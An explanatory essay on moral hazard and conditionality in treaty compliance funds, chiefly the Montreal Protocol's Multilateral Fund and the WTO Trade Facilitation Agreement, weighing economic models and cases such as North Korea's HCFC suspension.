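# Moral hazard and conditionality in treaty compliance assistance funds

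## How treaty compliance funds work and why they raise an incentive problem

Governments set up compliance assistance funds under or alongside a treaty to help parties pay for meeting their obligations. The best-known example is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Since its Kigali Amendment of 2016, the Protocol has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

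Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, recently exceeded its HFC limit. According to *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025), the government sent the other parties an explanation and a plan to return to compliance by 2035. In November 2025 the parties remarked on the long timeline and asked for a revised plan, due after the Multilateral Fund had approved the country's HFC programme. If the government's explanation were that it could not afford to comply but would do so once others paid, the other parties would have to decide how far to believe it.

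A party's claim that it cannot comply may be true. Incapacity means that a party lacks the money, staff, technology or administrative control needed to comply, whatever its intentions. Strategic noncompliance means that a government falls short, or appears to, in order to gain something such as aid or easier terms. Delayed effort is less calculating and probably harder to spot. The government could take a step now, perhaps a cheap one like licensing imports, but postpones it because it expects aid to pay for it later. All three produce the same evidence, a reported figure above a limit, and one shortfall can involve some of each. Sometimes the figure itself is in doubt. At the same 2025 meeting, the parties told Mali that it could either submit a plan of action or ask to revise the data behind its baseline, the past level of use from which the treaty calculates required reductions.

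The standard remedy is conditionality, which makes aid depend on stated actions or results by the recipient. Conditionality can get a government to act when it is able to but would rather wait, but when a government is unable to act, it withholds the money that would have solved the problem.

### Moral hazard

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Nineteenth-century fire insurers used it for the risk that an owner would grow careless, or even set a fire, once someone else would pay for the building. Economists dropped most of the moral tone and use the term for cases where a party makes less effort because someone else bears part of the cost of failure and cannot fully observe that effort. Observation matters because an insurer that could watch every building would write the precautions into the policy.

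A made-up example shows the arithmetic. A government can spend $2 million on a measure that lowers its chance of missing a treaty limit from 60% to 20%. Missing the limit would cost it $10 million. The measure therefore saves $4 million on average, and the government takes it. Now let a fund promise to bear 60% of the cost of any failure. The government's own loss falls to $4 million, the measure saves it only $1.6 million, and it keeps its $2 million. In general the government acts when

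c < (1 − s) × Δp × L

where c is the cost of the measure, s the share of the loss that the fund bears, Δp the fall in the chance of failure and L the loss. Raising s shrinks the right-hand side. The formula assumes, though, that the government has the $2 million. If it does not, the comparison is idle, and money in advance is the only thing that will produce the measure.

Compliance funds also differ from insurers, which compensate for losses. The Multilateral Fund mostly pays for the measure itself, which lowers c and makes governments more willing to take it. The concern is then that funding distorts timing and prices. A government that expects a grant in three years has a reason not to spend its own money today, and a factory that expects reimbursement has a reason to quote a high cost.

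The quoted cost raises a different problem from slack effort. Economists use the term hidden action when the payer cannot see what the recipient does, such as whether customs officers really inspect shipments. Hidden information is something the recipient knows about itself that the payer does not, such as what a conversion costs or how much the treasury could spare. Paying only for visible results helps against hidden action but much less against hidden information, because a country that would have complied anyway can deliver the results and collect the money. Aid in that case lacks additionality, the degree to which aid pays for action that would not have happened without it.

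### The Multilateral Fund

The original Protocol offered developing countries a grace period in which they could increase their use of the controlled chemicals before taking on commitments. This was not enough for China and India, which expected their refrigerator industries to grow. They stayed outside the treaty and wanted money and technology in return for joining. At their London meeting in 1990, the parties tightened the reduction schedules, extended controls to ten more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and two solvents, and created the Fund. From then on, money was part of the bargain over obligations.

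The rules on who pays and who receives are in the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), written by the treaty's expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The 144 Article 5 countries are developing countries that have later deadlines under the Protocol and may draw on the Fund. To qualify, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) per head in a year, either when the treaty took effect for it or at some point before 1999. All other parties contribute in proportion to their share of the United Nations budget, with no party's share above 22%. They may pay in cash, in promissory notes or through their own projects in recipient countries.

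The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying compared with what the country would otherwise have spent. It will help a manufacturer convert a production line to a substitute chemical, but it will not buy a factory that the manufacturer would have built anyway. The parties' list of eligible costs includes patents and royalties, training, the early retirement of equipment, and recycling. The Multilateral Fund (2025) reported to the parties that, for HFC producers, the list also includes lost profits from closing a plant and compensation for displaced workers.

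Costs have to be "agreed" because nobody can observe what a country would otherwise have spent. The Fund's governing body, the Executive Committee, deals with this partly by setting fixed ceilings. For household refrigerators the ceiling is $13.76 per kilogram of HFCs, so a factory that uses 50 tonnes a year can receive at most $688,000, whatever cost it quotes. Production capacity installed after 1 January 2020 (2024 for a group of mostly Gulf and South Asian countries) is not eligible for funding, so nobody can profit by building a plant in order to be paid for converting it. The countries that consume the least, whose HFCs go into repairing equipment, receive set sums of $135,000 to $360,000 for reaching their first 10% cut, with larger sums for those that used more in the past.

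Donors and recipients share control of these decisions. The Executive Committee has seven members from each group. In 2025 the recipient members included Argentina, China and Lesotho, and the donor members included Japan, Italy and the United States. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. Neither group can therefore impose conditions or approve funding without support from the other.

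By December 2025 the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. That total includes the agencies' support costs, and about 13% of the projects were still unfinished. The Fund began with $240 million for 1991–1993, and from 1994 to 2023 its three-year budgets ranged from $450 million to $573 million. The budget for 2024–2026 rose to $965 million, but more than $400 million of that was carried over from earlier periods.

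In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, puts new contributions at $360 million and the carry-over at $335 million. The new contributions are the smallest in nominal terms since the first three years. The budget is also far below the advisers' estimate of need. The panel estimated $1.282–1.755 billion in May, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel took a revised range of $1.230–1.692 billion to Kigali.

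Those numbers alone do not show that donors have left recipients short. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts the earlier debate. Australia and the United States said that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed, and the large carry-over gives that claim some support. Several donors wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume. The panel had used baselines, as instructed, and conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join. China, Indonesia and others wanted a budget that matched the panel's figures. Small states objected that even those figures covered little beyond fixed costs and training, so a total that looks ample could still be too small for them. The underlying problem is again hidden information, this time about the needs of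 144 countries.

### The Global Environment Facility and the transition economies

The Protocol classed most of the transition economies, the formerly communist states of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, as developed countries. They therefore had the early deadlines and owed contributions to the Multilateral Fund, but could not draw on it. Then their economies collapsed, and in 1995 several of them, the largest being Russia, told the other parties that they could not meet their deadlines.

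The Global Environment Facility could fund projects in transition economies, which the Multilateral Fund could not, because eligibility depended largely on whether a country could borrow from the World Bank or receive United Nations development aid. Governments launched the facility in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank and made it a separate institution in 1994. It pays the incremental costs of projects that benefit the global environment, and it is the funding arm of several treaties, including the conventions on climate change and biodiversity. Protecting the ozone layer was one of its four original fields.

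The Montreal Protocol's bodies decided whether a transition economy was complying, but the Facility provided the money and answered to its own Council. Developing countries hold 16 of the Council's 32 seats, developed countries 14 and transition economies 2. The Facility also has a much broader remit than the Multilateral Fund. Pledges for its current four-year period passed $4.5 billion in November 2026, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*, but that money has to cover all its fields of work.

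Traces of the old division between countries remain in the Executive Committee's membership. Kyrgyzstan sat on the committee as a recipient in 2025, whereas the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists neighbouring Kazakhstan among the 2026 members from outside the recipient group.

### What happens when a party misses its limits

Every party reports its production and consumption each year, and 194 of 198 had submitted their 2024 figures by the end of October 2025. When a figure exceeds a limit, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a body of ten governments that the parties established in 1992. Another party or the Secretariat can also raise a case, and a party can raise its own by declaring that it cannot comply despite its best efforts in good faith. The Committee examines the explanation, usually asks for a plan with dated targets, and recommends a response. The Meeting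 of the Parties, the annual assembly of all member governments, makes the decision.

An indicative list sets out the measures the Meeting can take. Item A is assistance, including money, training and help with collecting data. Item B is a caution. Item C is suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including trade in the controlled chemicals and access to the financial mechanism. The Meeting can combine these measures, and it has now used all three with North Korea. The case concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. The figures below are in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, and the limits for 2023 and 2024 come from North Korea's plan of action or the Protocol's schedule.

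| Year | Consumption: reported / limit | Production: reported / limit | Response of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90.6 / 78.0 | 31.8 / 27.6 | Assistance and a caution |
| 2019 | 72.27 / 70.2 | 26.95 / 24.8 | Assistance and a caution |
| 2023 | 57.76 / 33.2 | 24.77 / 0 | Suspension of HCFC trade, decided in 2025 |
| 2024 | 51.43 / 50.7 | 21.61 / 17.9 | Covered by the same suspension |

The Executive Committee had already approved $22.9 million for the country by the first of these decisions, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15* of 2014. The parties kept the country eligible for aid to the degree that it was working towards its targets. Six years later, when approvals had risen to $23.6 million, they took much the same position in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* and made further help subject to United Nations sanctions. The suspension came in the Ozone Secretariat's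 *Decision XXXVII/12* of November 2025, eleven years after the first caution. It was the first suspension in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Some of the record suggests that North Korea was unable to comply. It cut its consumption by more than two fifths between 2013 and 2024, and between the 2014 and 2020 decisions the Executive Committee approved only about $660,000 in new money for it. But the government never explained why it missed its 2021 targets by a few hundredths of a tonne or its 2023 targets by a wide margin, although the Implementation Committee had taken up the case in five recommendations and a letter of explanation takes very little effort. The parties could act without settling whether North Korea had been unable to comply. They stopped the trade in HCFCs, left the country's access to the Fund out of the decision, and provided that the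 suspension will end when North Korea's own reported data show it is back within its limits, unless they decide otherwise first.

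## The case that compliance funds reward shortfall and delay

In 2014 and again in 2020, the parties to the Montreal Protocol kept North Korea eligible for aid although it had exceeded its limits. Little new money followed, but other recipients could see that a country could fall short and remain eligible for the Fund's money. Critics of compliance funds object more to that signal than to the sums. They argue that governments comply when it is in their interest and that aid changes that interest, so paying countries because they have not complied gives them a reason not to comply.

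Defenders can reply that countries keep most of their treaty commitments with very little punishment, and that this record would be worse if governments were as calculating as the critics suppose. The critics answer that the record is a poor guide to governments' motives.

### What a good compliance record shows

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the good compliance record but disputed what the "managerial" school inferred from it. Scholars in that school attribute most shortfalls to incapacity, vague rules or outside shocks, and prefer help to punishment. In the paper's example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without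 noticing that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break. A high compliance rate may mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or only that they promise little. To tell these apart, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

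A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper treaties should need heavier punishments. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each gains from the other's cut but would gain more by cheating, and as the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating, the cheat must lose at least as much from retaliation as it gains by cheating. If next period's gains count for 95% of today's, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

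The history that Downs and colleagues cite fits this reasonably well. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic under the new World Trade Organization. The evidence from oil tankers is less clear. For more than two decades, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. From 1978, new rules required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that didn't comply. Detention cost an operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. But a missing tank is also much easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the heavier punishment does not explain all of the improvement.

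Downs and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments had ratified it. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, extends their argument to environmental treaties in general. Several European countries, for example, had met the 1985 target of a 30% cut in sulphur emissions almost as soon as they signed up to it. Yet Victor doubts that rich countries would have banned the worst ozone-depleting chemicals so quickly without the Protocol. The "shallow" label also doesn't fit the poorer members well, since Victor judges that few of them would have joined without the Multilateral Fund. He writes that when countries facing little pressure at home take on costly commitments, the explanation is almost always compensation.

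Only the argument's warning about selection and its point about motives bear on aid. If nearly all of a fund's recipients meet their limits, the limits may have been easy, and the record alone cannot show that the money produced the effort. Motives matter because some violations do not come from a shortage of staff or money, so technical help would not cure them. For example, Japan built larger warships in the interwar years than it had announced, and governments protect industries whose political support they need.

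The argument about punishment applies less directly to compliance funds, because the tariff model contains no payments and so cannot show whether aid weakens effort. A payment that a state receives only if it complies works much like a penalty, since both make complying more attractive relative to cheating. Downs and colleagues allow that deep cooperation can survive without much enforcement if the incentive to cheat shrinks, for instance because prices or technology change. A fund that pays for a substitute chemical also reduces that incentive. Their argument still implies that governments must believe the threat to withhold the money, and that the sums at stake must grow with the cost of the obligation.

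### Four ways to exploit a fund

Critics often conflate several kinds of behaviour that call for different remedies. The bluntest is claiming incapacity, when a government that could pay for a measure reports that it cannot, or quotes the highest of several plausible costs. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because, as Kerr (1995) points out in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, heavy state involvement in the economy and poor statistics often hide a developing country's true costs. In 1990 many developing-country governments did not know these costs themselves.

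A government can delay action while it waits for aid without making any false statement. The National's *After you countries yet to cash in on 300bn climate jackpot* (2025) quotes Yalchin Rafiyev, Azerbaijan's lead negotiator at the COP29 climate summit, as saying that before the summit's finance deal, a lack of cash "could have been a valid reason" to delay. Governments therefore had reason to think that waiting for money was acceptable. But in May 2025, months after the deal, only 22 of 195 countries had submitted their new climate plans. Some of the rest told Rafiyev of technical problems and others were waiting on political events, so the lack of a finance deal was not the only cause of delay.

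A government can also raise its baseline. According to Kerr, the 1990 terms let a developing country increase its CFC use until 1997, then set its limits as percentages of its average use in 1995–97, or of 0.3 kilograms per head if that was lower. If a country would normally have averaged 1,000 tonnes, the first 20% cut would bring it down to 800. If it let its average rise to 1,200, it would only have to cut to 960, and it would have more equipment for the Fund to convert. The per-head ceiling limited this, but only loosely for a populous country with little industry. Critics later made a similar accusation about HFC-23, a waste gas that some factories earned money by destroying.

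Countries hold out for more money before they have any obligation to miss. India and China bargained hard over the London terms of 1990, and according to Victor a coalition led by India refused to tighten the Protocol unless the parties created a fund. Kerr observes that countries could bargain hardest when they knew how much the others needed them. Rich countries could threaten in return to keep changing the world's technical standards until everyone else had to convert without help. Most of the Fund's projects in its first three years went to large countries or to firms with some foreign ownership. Bargaining power may partly explain this, though large projects also cost less to prepare and approve for each tonne they eliminate.

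Of the three behaviors, waiting comes closest to moral hazard in insurance. Claiming incapacity exploits information that donors lack. Holding out is not strictly moral hazard, because donors can see what is happening.

### What formal models of transfers find

In Kerr's model, a group of rich countries, treated as one bloc, wants to buy environmental protection from a developing country, and only the developing country knows its own costs. In a made-up example, some countries can carry out a project for 4 and others only for 10, and the fund cannot tell which is which. If it offers everyone 10, all the projects go ahead, but each low-cost country receives 6 more than it needs.

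The fund can do better by letting each country choose between carrying out the whole project for 7 and half of it for 5. A high-cost country takes the half, which just covers its costs. A low-cost country earns 3 either way, so it has no reason to pretend its costs are high, and a slightly better offer for the whole project will lead it to choose that. For one country of each kind, the fund now pays 12 instead of 20, but it gets only half the project from the high-cost country.

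Kerr derives the same pattern for the general case. The country with the lowest possible cost does the efficient amount, and every other country does too little. If costs are spread evenly over a range, the best scheme for the donors treats a country whose unit cost is 3 above the minimum as if its cost were 6 above. A country with high costs loses projects because other countries might exaggerate their costs.

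In Kerr's model, donors can avoid this problem by signing the contract before anyone knows the costs. They can then offer efficient terms to every type of country and recover the expected surplus through an entry payment. She concedes that poor countries are unlikely to pay rich ones a large sum in return for uncertain money later. In the London deal, developing countries accepted obligations instead of making such a payment, and in 1995 it was still doubtful whether anyone would enforce them. The model also assumes binding contracts and a single round of negotiation. In a longer relationship, Kerr notes, countries have a further reason to hide low costs, because revealing them reduces what they can get later. This matters for a fund that negotiates a new budget every three years.

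*Funding Global Public Goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen 2012) models a recipient that sets the price for a project that would benefit two donors. Suppose the project costs the recipient 4 and is worth 6 to one donor and 5 to the other. If the donors act separately, the recipient can get at most 6. If they can form a joint fund, it can ask for 11, the project's combined value to them, and its profit rises from 2 to 7. The recipient asks for less when it is less certain that both donors can get the money past their domestic opponents.

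This result depends heavily on who moves first and on there being only one recipient. Competition between recipients would lower the price. The model also implies that donors would never create a joint fund if they could decide beforehand whether to have one, yet they created the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Bayer and Urpelainen accept that the Fund's recipients did not capture the donors' whole benefit. They think the word "agreed" in "agreed incremental costs" leaves room for bargaining, and they recommend that donors set a ceiling on funding in advance. The Executive Committee's maximum payments per kilogram are ceilings of this kind.

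A different model casts doubt on ceilings for the fund as a whole. In *The strategic dimension of financing global public goods*, Kornek and Edenhofer (2020) consider identical countries that each decide whether to join a fund and then how much pollution to cut. Members that cut more than average receive money from those that cut less. The fund can compensate members for total costs or marginal costs (the cost of the last tonne cut), or divide a fixed sum in proportion to effort.

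A country stays in the fund because it expects the others to do less if it leaves. If the fund compensates total costs, the remaining members halve their effort when a country leaves, at least if benefits rise linearly with effort and costs rise with its square. Leaving would then make a country worse off, so every country makes the cuts that are best for the group. If the fund is a fixed sum, the remaining members share it with one fewer country and carry on much as before, so the country that left benefits from their effort for free. A fund based on marginal costs achieves the full gain from cooperation among three countries but only 4% of it among a hundred, and a fund with a fixed sum does no better.

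Many real funds have a fixed budget, but this result is limited evidence against them because the model's countries are identical and so cannot include permanent donors and recipients. Free-riding in the model also means staying out, whereas the Multilateral Fund's recipients have already joined and the worry is about what they do next. The best design also depends on knowing each country's total costs, which Kornek and Edenhofer admit are hard to measure and which Kerr's low-cost countries have a strong incentive to overstate. Donors therefore face a trade-off, since a firm ceiling protects them from inflated demands but may also weaken the incentive to do more.

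### A worked example of waiting

None of these models isolates the choice between acting now and waiting for aid, but a simple example can. Suppose complying costs a capable state 10 and brings it benefits of 12, and the state values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's. If it complies now, it gains 2. If a fund will pay 8 next year to any state that has not yet complied, the state can wait and gain 2 + 8 = 10 a year later, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today. The state therefore waits, even though it could afford to comply now and would profit from doing so.

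The fund might try to discourage this by refusing some applications. If it refuses with probability p, waiting is worth

0.9 × [2 + 8 × (1 − p)] = 9 − 7.2p

and that does not fall to 2 until p reaches about 97%. Occasional toughness will not do. And the fund cannot be this tough with capable states alone unless it knows which they are. Consider a poorer state for which compliance also costs 10 but brings only 6. It would lose 4 by acting without help, so it never does. With 8 from the fund it would comply. A fund that refuses 98% of applications gets the capable state to act at once and leaves the poorer one out of compliance 98% of the time.

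The fund could instead pay the same 8 to states that act now. The capable state then compares 10 with 9 and stops waiting. The poorer state also does better by acting at once.

| What the fund does | Capable state acts now | Capable state waits | Poorer state acts now | Poorer state waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fund | 2 | 1.8 | −4 | 0 |
| Pays 8 next year to states that have not complied | 2 | 9 | −4 | 3.6 |
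| The same, but refuses 98% of applications | 2 | 1.94 | −4 | 0.07 |
| Also pays 8 to states that act now | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3.6 |

The drawback of paying early movers is that some of the money is not additional. With ten capable and ten poorer states, the fund spends 160, and 80 of that goes to capable states that would have acted at once if the fund had never existed. A fund that could identify the poorer states would need only the other 80. But a fund that cannot tell them apart, and pays only latecomers, also spends 160, because the capable states wait to be paid, and it gets compliance a year later. Paying early movers is clearly more expensive only if many capable states would have gone first anyway, for instance because voters at home demanded it.

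Capable states wait in this example because the money goes to those that have not complied. Expecting aid does not necessarily cause delay. In the model in *Altruistic Foreign Aid and Climate Change Mitigation*, a generous rich country decides how much to give only after seeing how much pollution everyone has cut. Each developing country is better off when the world is richer, because the donor then gives more. Countries that foresee this make the cuts that are best for the world, so expecting aid increases their effort.

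Under that model, donors should not promise a fixed sum in advance. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation*, come close to the opposite advice. Their donors are self-interested and might keep the money once the recipient has done its part. If donors cannot bind themselves, paying after results is the cheapest option where it works, but it may not work for a small country with little clean technology, high investment costs and large cuts to make. Such a country may need the money after it invests but before the results are in. Donors do best by giving the money in advance to a third party that releases it once the results are in. Which advice fits a real fund depends on whether recipients trust the donors to pay.

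### What the argument assumes

The example treats the state as a single agent that compares payoffs, but real delay often begins in disputes within a country. Downs and colleagues trace many breaches of trade rules to leaders who gain more from pleasing a protected industry than they lose with voters. Casella and Eichengreen (1996), in *Can Foreign Aid Accelerate Stabilisation?*, study countries that put off economic reform because rival factions each hold out for the other to bear the cost. Aid can change how long they hold out, even though nobody is deciding for the country as a whole. According to Hörisch, in *Does foreign aid delay stabilization*, their main result is that aid prolongs the delay if donors announce or pay it after certain critical dates. Hörisch re-examines how they reached this result, so it is safer to treat it as a possibility than as a rule. Taking divisions within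 the state into account does not always weaken the critics' case, because a ministry may be eager to act while the factories it regulates wait for a grant.

The argument also holds only if the aid is worth more to a state than what it loses by waiting. In the example, with no penalty for delay, any payment above about 0.22 is enough to make the capable state wait. But if it would also lose 8 from a year's delay, say in trade, it would act at once. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and Kerr thinks that small, open economies had so little bargaining power that some may have gained nothing from the deal or even lost. Holding out was a realistic strategy for India and China, but much less so for a small island that imported all its refrigerants.

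Finally, the case depends on capacity being hard to observe. It often is, but governments reveal a good deal by what they do at home. When the United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978, other countries got some idea of what giving up that use would cost. Much of the Multilateral Fund's early money paid for surveys of how countries used the controlled substances, which revealed some costs but probably also gave governments and firms information they could withhold. If the evidence were good enough and donors were willing to refuse, a fund could turn down the capable state every time and the poorer state never, and the 97% figure would no longer matter.

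## The case that most shortfalls are real incapacity and aid is owed

In the example of waiting, half of the twenty states were capable, so half of the fund's 160 went to states that would have acted anyway. If only one were capable, 152 of the 160 would go to states that would not have complied without aid. Moral hazard is therefore a serious problem only if many of the states that fall short could have done better. Defenders of compliance aid think few could. Many recipients add that rich countries owe them the money in any case.

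### Why states fall short

The managerial school takes its main ideas from the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes. Their paper *On Compliance* (1993) assumes that states tend to keep their treaty promises. They do not claim to have measured this, because nobody can say what compliance rate to assign to a state like Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. For the same reason, they argue, nobody can prove that states comply only when it suits them.

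They prefer the more trusting assumption because it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties, and they find it plausible for two reasons. A ministry that recalculated the value of every obligation each year would get little else done, so officials follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Governments also spend years negotiating terms they can accept, which they would hardly do if they did not expect those terms to bind them.

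This argument does not rest on a good compliance record, so the warning from Downs and colleagues about such records weakens it less than one might expect. For the same reason, its central claim, that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, has little data behind it. Chayes and Chayes appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs and to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Keohane found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which a commitment became inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. The United States rarely lacks staff or money, so his count is not evidence about incapacity.

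If governments seldom intend to break their promises, the shortfalls must have other causes. One is unclear language. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers limit their American sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether that broke the rules. Another is that industries take years to change, so a country assessed halfway through the change can look like a violator.

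Limited capacity matters most for compliance funds. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments run such tests. But to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes a law, detailed regulations, people to enforce them and enough technical knowledge to choose among the options. Even rich states fail at this kind of regulation. The United States and West Germany both controlled nuclear exports, yet inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in both countries. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC use. An expert group concluded that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

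Chayes and Chayes prefer to call these explanations "defences", in the courtroom sense. A state offers one to excuse an apparent breach, and if the other parties accept it, there was no violation. Only a state that has acted in good faith can use a defence, which in principle rules out strategic noncompliance. But the other parties still have to judge whether the state is sincere, which is what worries the critics.

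An example from the Protocol shows how hard that judgement can be. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes five developing countries whose reported use per head in 1995 was too high for Article 5 status. Kuwait blamed a typing error in its halon data, and Lebanon disputed the population statistics. The corrections brought both countries back under the threshold, so they kept their status. Each explanation may well have been true, but the government that gave it also stood to gain money from it.

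The managerial school also doubts that a treaty needs every party to comply on time. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit on interstate highways, and the police tolerate it because the roads still work. Chayes and Chayes think treaties likewise need only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on what is at stake. On that view, stopping a country's aid would be pointless if it had missed a target by a few hundredths of a tonne, as North Korea did in 2021.

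They recommend combining help with openness. Their later book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argues that sanctions are too costly and too hard to organise to be reliable. It instead proposes a continuing dialogue in which governments, international officials and private organisations work out what the rules require and who is falling behind.

The ozone treaty's early trouble with data is a rough test of whether shortfalls come from incapacity. In 1993 the Implementation Committee invited nine parties that had persistently failed to report their baselines to come and explain why. Six came, and five parties submitted the data at the meeting or shortly before. Victor thinks the invitation gave them a useful deadline, but the Fund's grants for collecting data helped far more. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline.

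That result fits the managerial view, though the governments that set up a programme early may have been the most eager to comply. Counting imports also costs much less than closing a factory.

### Payment as part of a bargain

Recipients can argue that they are owed aid regardless of how many countries are incapable, because industrial countries had made and used most of the world's CFCs. Under the London deal, developing countries accepted limits to help solve a problem they had barely caused, in return for payment of their incremental costs. According to Chayes and Chayes, no earlier treaty had promised significant money to cover such costs.

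On this account, the payment covers the cost of meeting the obligation. If complying costs a country an extra $4 million and it receives $4 million, it is no better off than if it had never taken on the obligation. The payment therefore funds work the country still has to do, rather than rewarding it for noncompliance.

The argument is a good answer to the charge that donors are doing recipients a favour, but it does not remove the incentive to overstate costs. It also fits CFCs better than HFCs, because China is now the world's largest producer of HFCs.

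The parties wrote the bargain into Article 5 of the Protocol at their London meeting. Under paragraph 5, the developing countries' capacity to fulfil their obligations, and their implementation of the controls, "will depend upon" whether the promised money and technology arrive. Under paragraph 6, a developing country may notify the Secretariat at any time that it has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet some or all of its obligations because the support was inadequate. The Secretariat sends the notice to the other parties, which must consider it at their next meeting, with due regard to paragraph 5, and decide what to do. Under paragraph 7, nobody may start the noncompliance procedure against the country over the matter before that meeting, and the parties can extend this protection.

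Under these paragraphs, late aid does not automatically cancel the obligation. The words "will depend upon" could express a legal condition or only a prediction, and all the parties, including donors, make the decision. On paper, the requirement to take all practicable steps rules out delaying effort, but the text does not define "practicable".

Donors' obligations were even looser. Most donors regarded their contributions to the Fund as binding, but the United States regarded them as voluntary, and Victor reports that the agreement was deliberately vague on the point. By the mid-1990s donors had failed to pay $119 million, or 22% of the agreed total. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, which were themselves asking for help to comply, owed half of that. Among the richer countries, only Italy and Portugal had persistently failed to pay. The Implementation Committee had never taken up a case of unpaid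 contributions. Victor thinks that raising the issue could have made the whole agreement collapse. He may be right, but recipients could fairly complain that the committee reviewed only their obligations.

### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures, applies the recipients' principle much more extensively. It has been in force since February 2017, and 162 of the WTO's 166 members have ratified it. They promise, for example, to publish their import procedures online and to create a "single window" through which traders can submit all their documents.

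Under Section II of the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement*, each developing country sorts its own duties into three categories. Category A duties apply from the start, or after a year for the least-developed countries. Category B duties apply after a transition period, and Category C duties are those the country says it can meet only after a transition period and with outside help. A country does not have to carry out a duty until it has the capacity to do so. Countries claim incapacity in advance under the Agreement, one duty at a time, whereas the Protocol lets a country plead lack of support after the fact.

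Countries do have to name dates, with some checks on postponing them. According to the WTO's *Extension of implementation dates*, a country can take up to 18 more months without anyone's approval, or three years if it is among the least developed. A longer or second postponement needs the consent of the agreement's committee. If a country cannot get an extension and still lacks the capacity, Article 18 provides for five independent experts to examine the case and make a recommendation.

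Countries have used Category C heavily. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counted 1,144 Category C duties in 97 countries in June 2026, an average of about twelve each. Fifty-two countries had asked for more time on 386 duties in Categories B and C, and they appear to have asked more than once for about 45% of them. Of the 364 requests made before the June meeting, 94 came after the deadline, and the committee had approved only 28 of these late requests. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* reported that three quarters of the requests concerned Category C. If that share still holds, countries have asked for more time on at most about a quarter of their Category C duties.

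Letting countries classify their own duties may have invited delay, as some of their choices look suspicious. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Definitive Implementation Dates* (2025) gives Egypt until June 2027 to meet two Category C duties, putting information online and running enquiry points for traders. That is more than ten years after the agreement took effect, and it is hard to believe that a country of Egypt's size could not have put the information online sooner. Thirteen countries have also carried out 41 Category C duties with their own resources, perhaps because they grew tired of waiting for help or had never needed it.

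Most of the evidence, however, suggests that the incapacity is real. If countries were using Category C mainly to hold out for money, they would tend to move duties into it. The WTO's *Shifting between categories B and C* counts 175 duties that countries have moved, and 128 of them went from C to B, which means that the country gave up its claim to need help. Countries have also finished 159 duties ahead of schedule, by an average of 20 months, and half of those were in Category C. Countries most often ask to postpone the single window, followed by cooperation between border agencies. Both require several ministries to work together, and the single window also requires a costly computer system, so incapacity is a natural explanation.

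Donors may account for a good part of the delay. By June 2026 countries had reported donor arrangements for only 26% of Category C duties. They had found no donor for 13%, and the status of 58% was unknown. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that several groups of developing countries raised concerns at an October meeting about the future of the fund set up to help them. A country that has no donor and does nothing is using the agreement as its drafters intended, even if it could have found the money itself.

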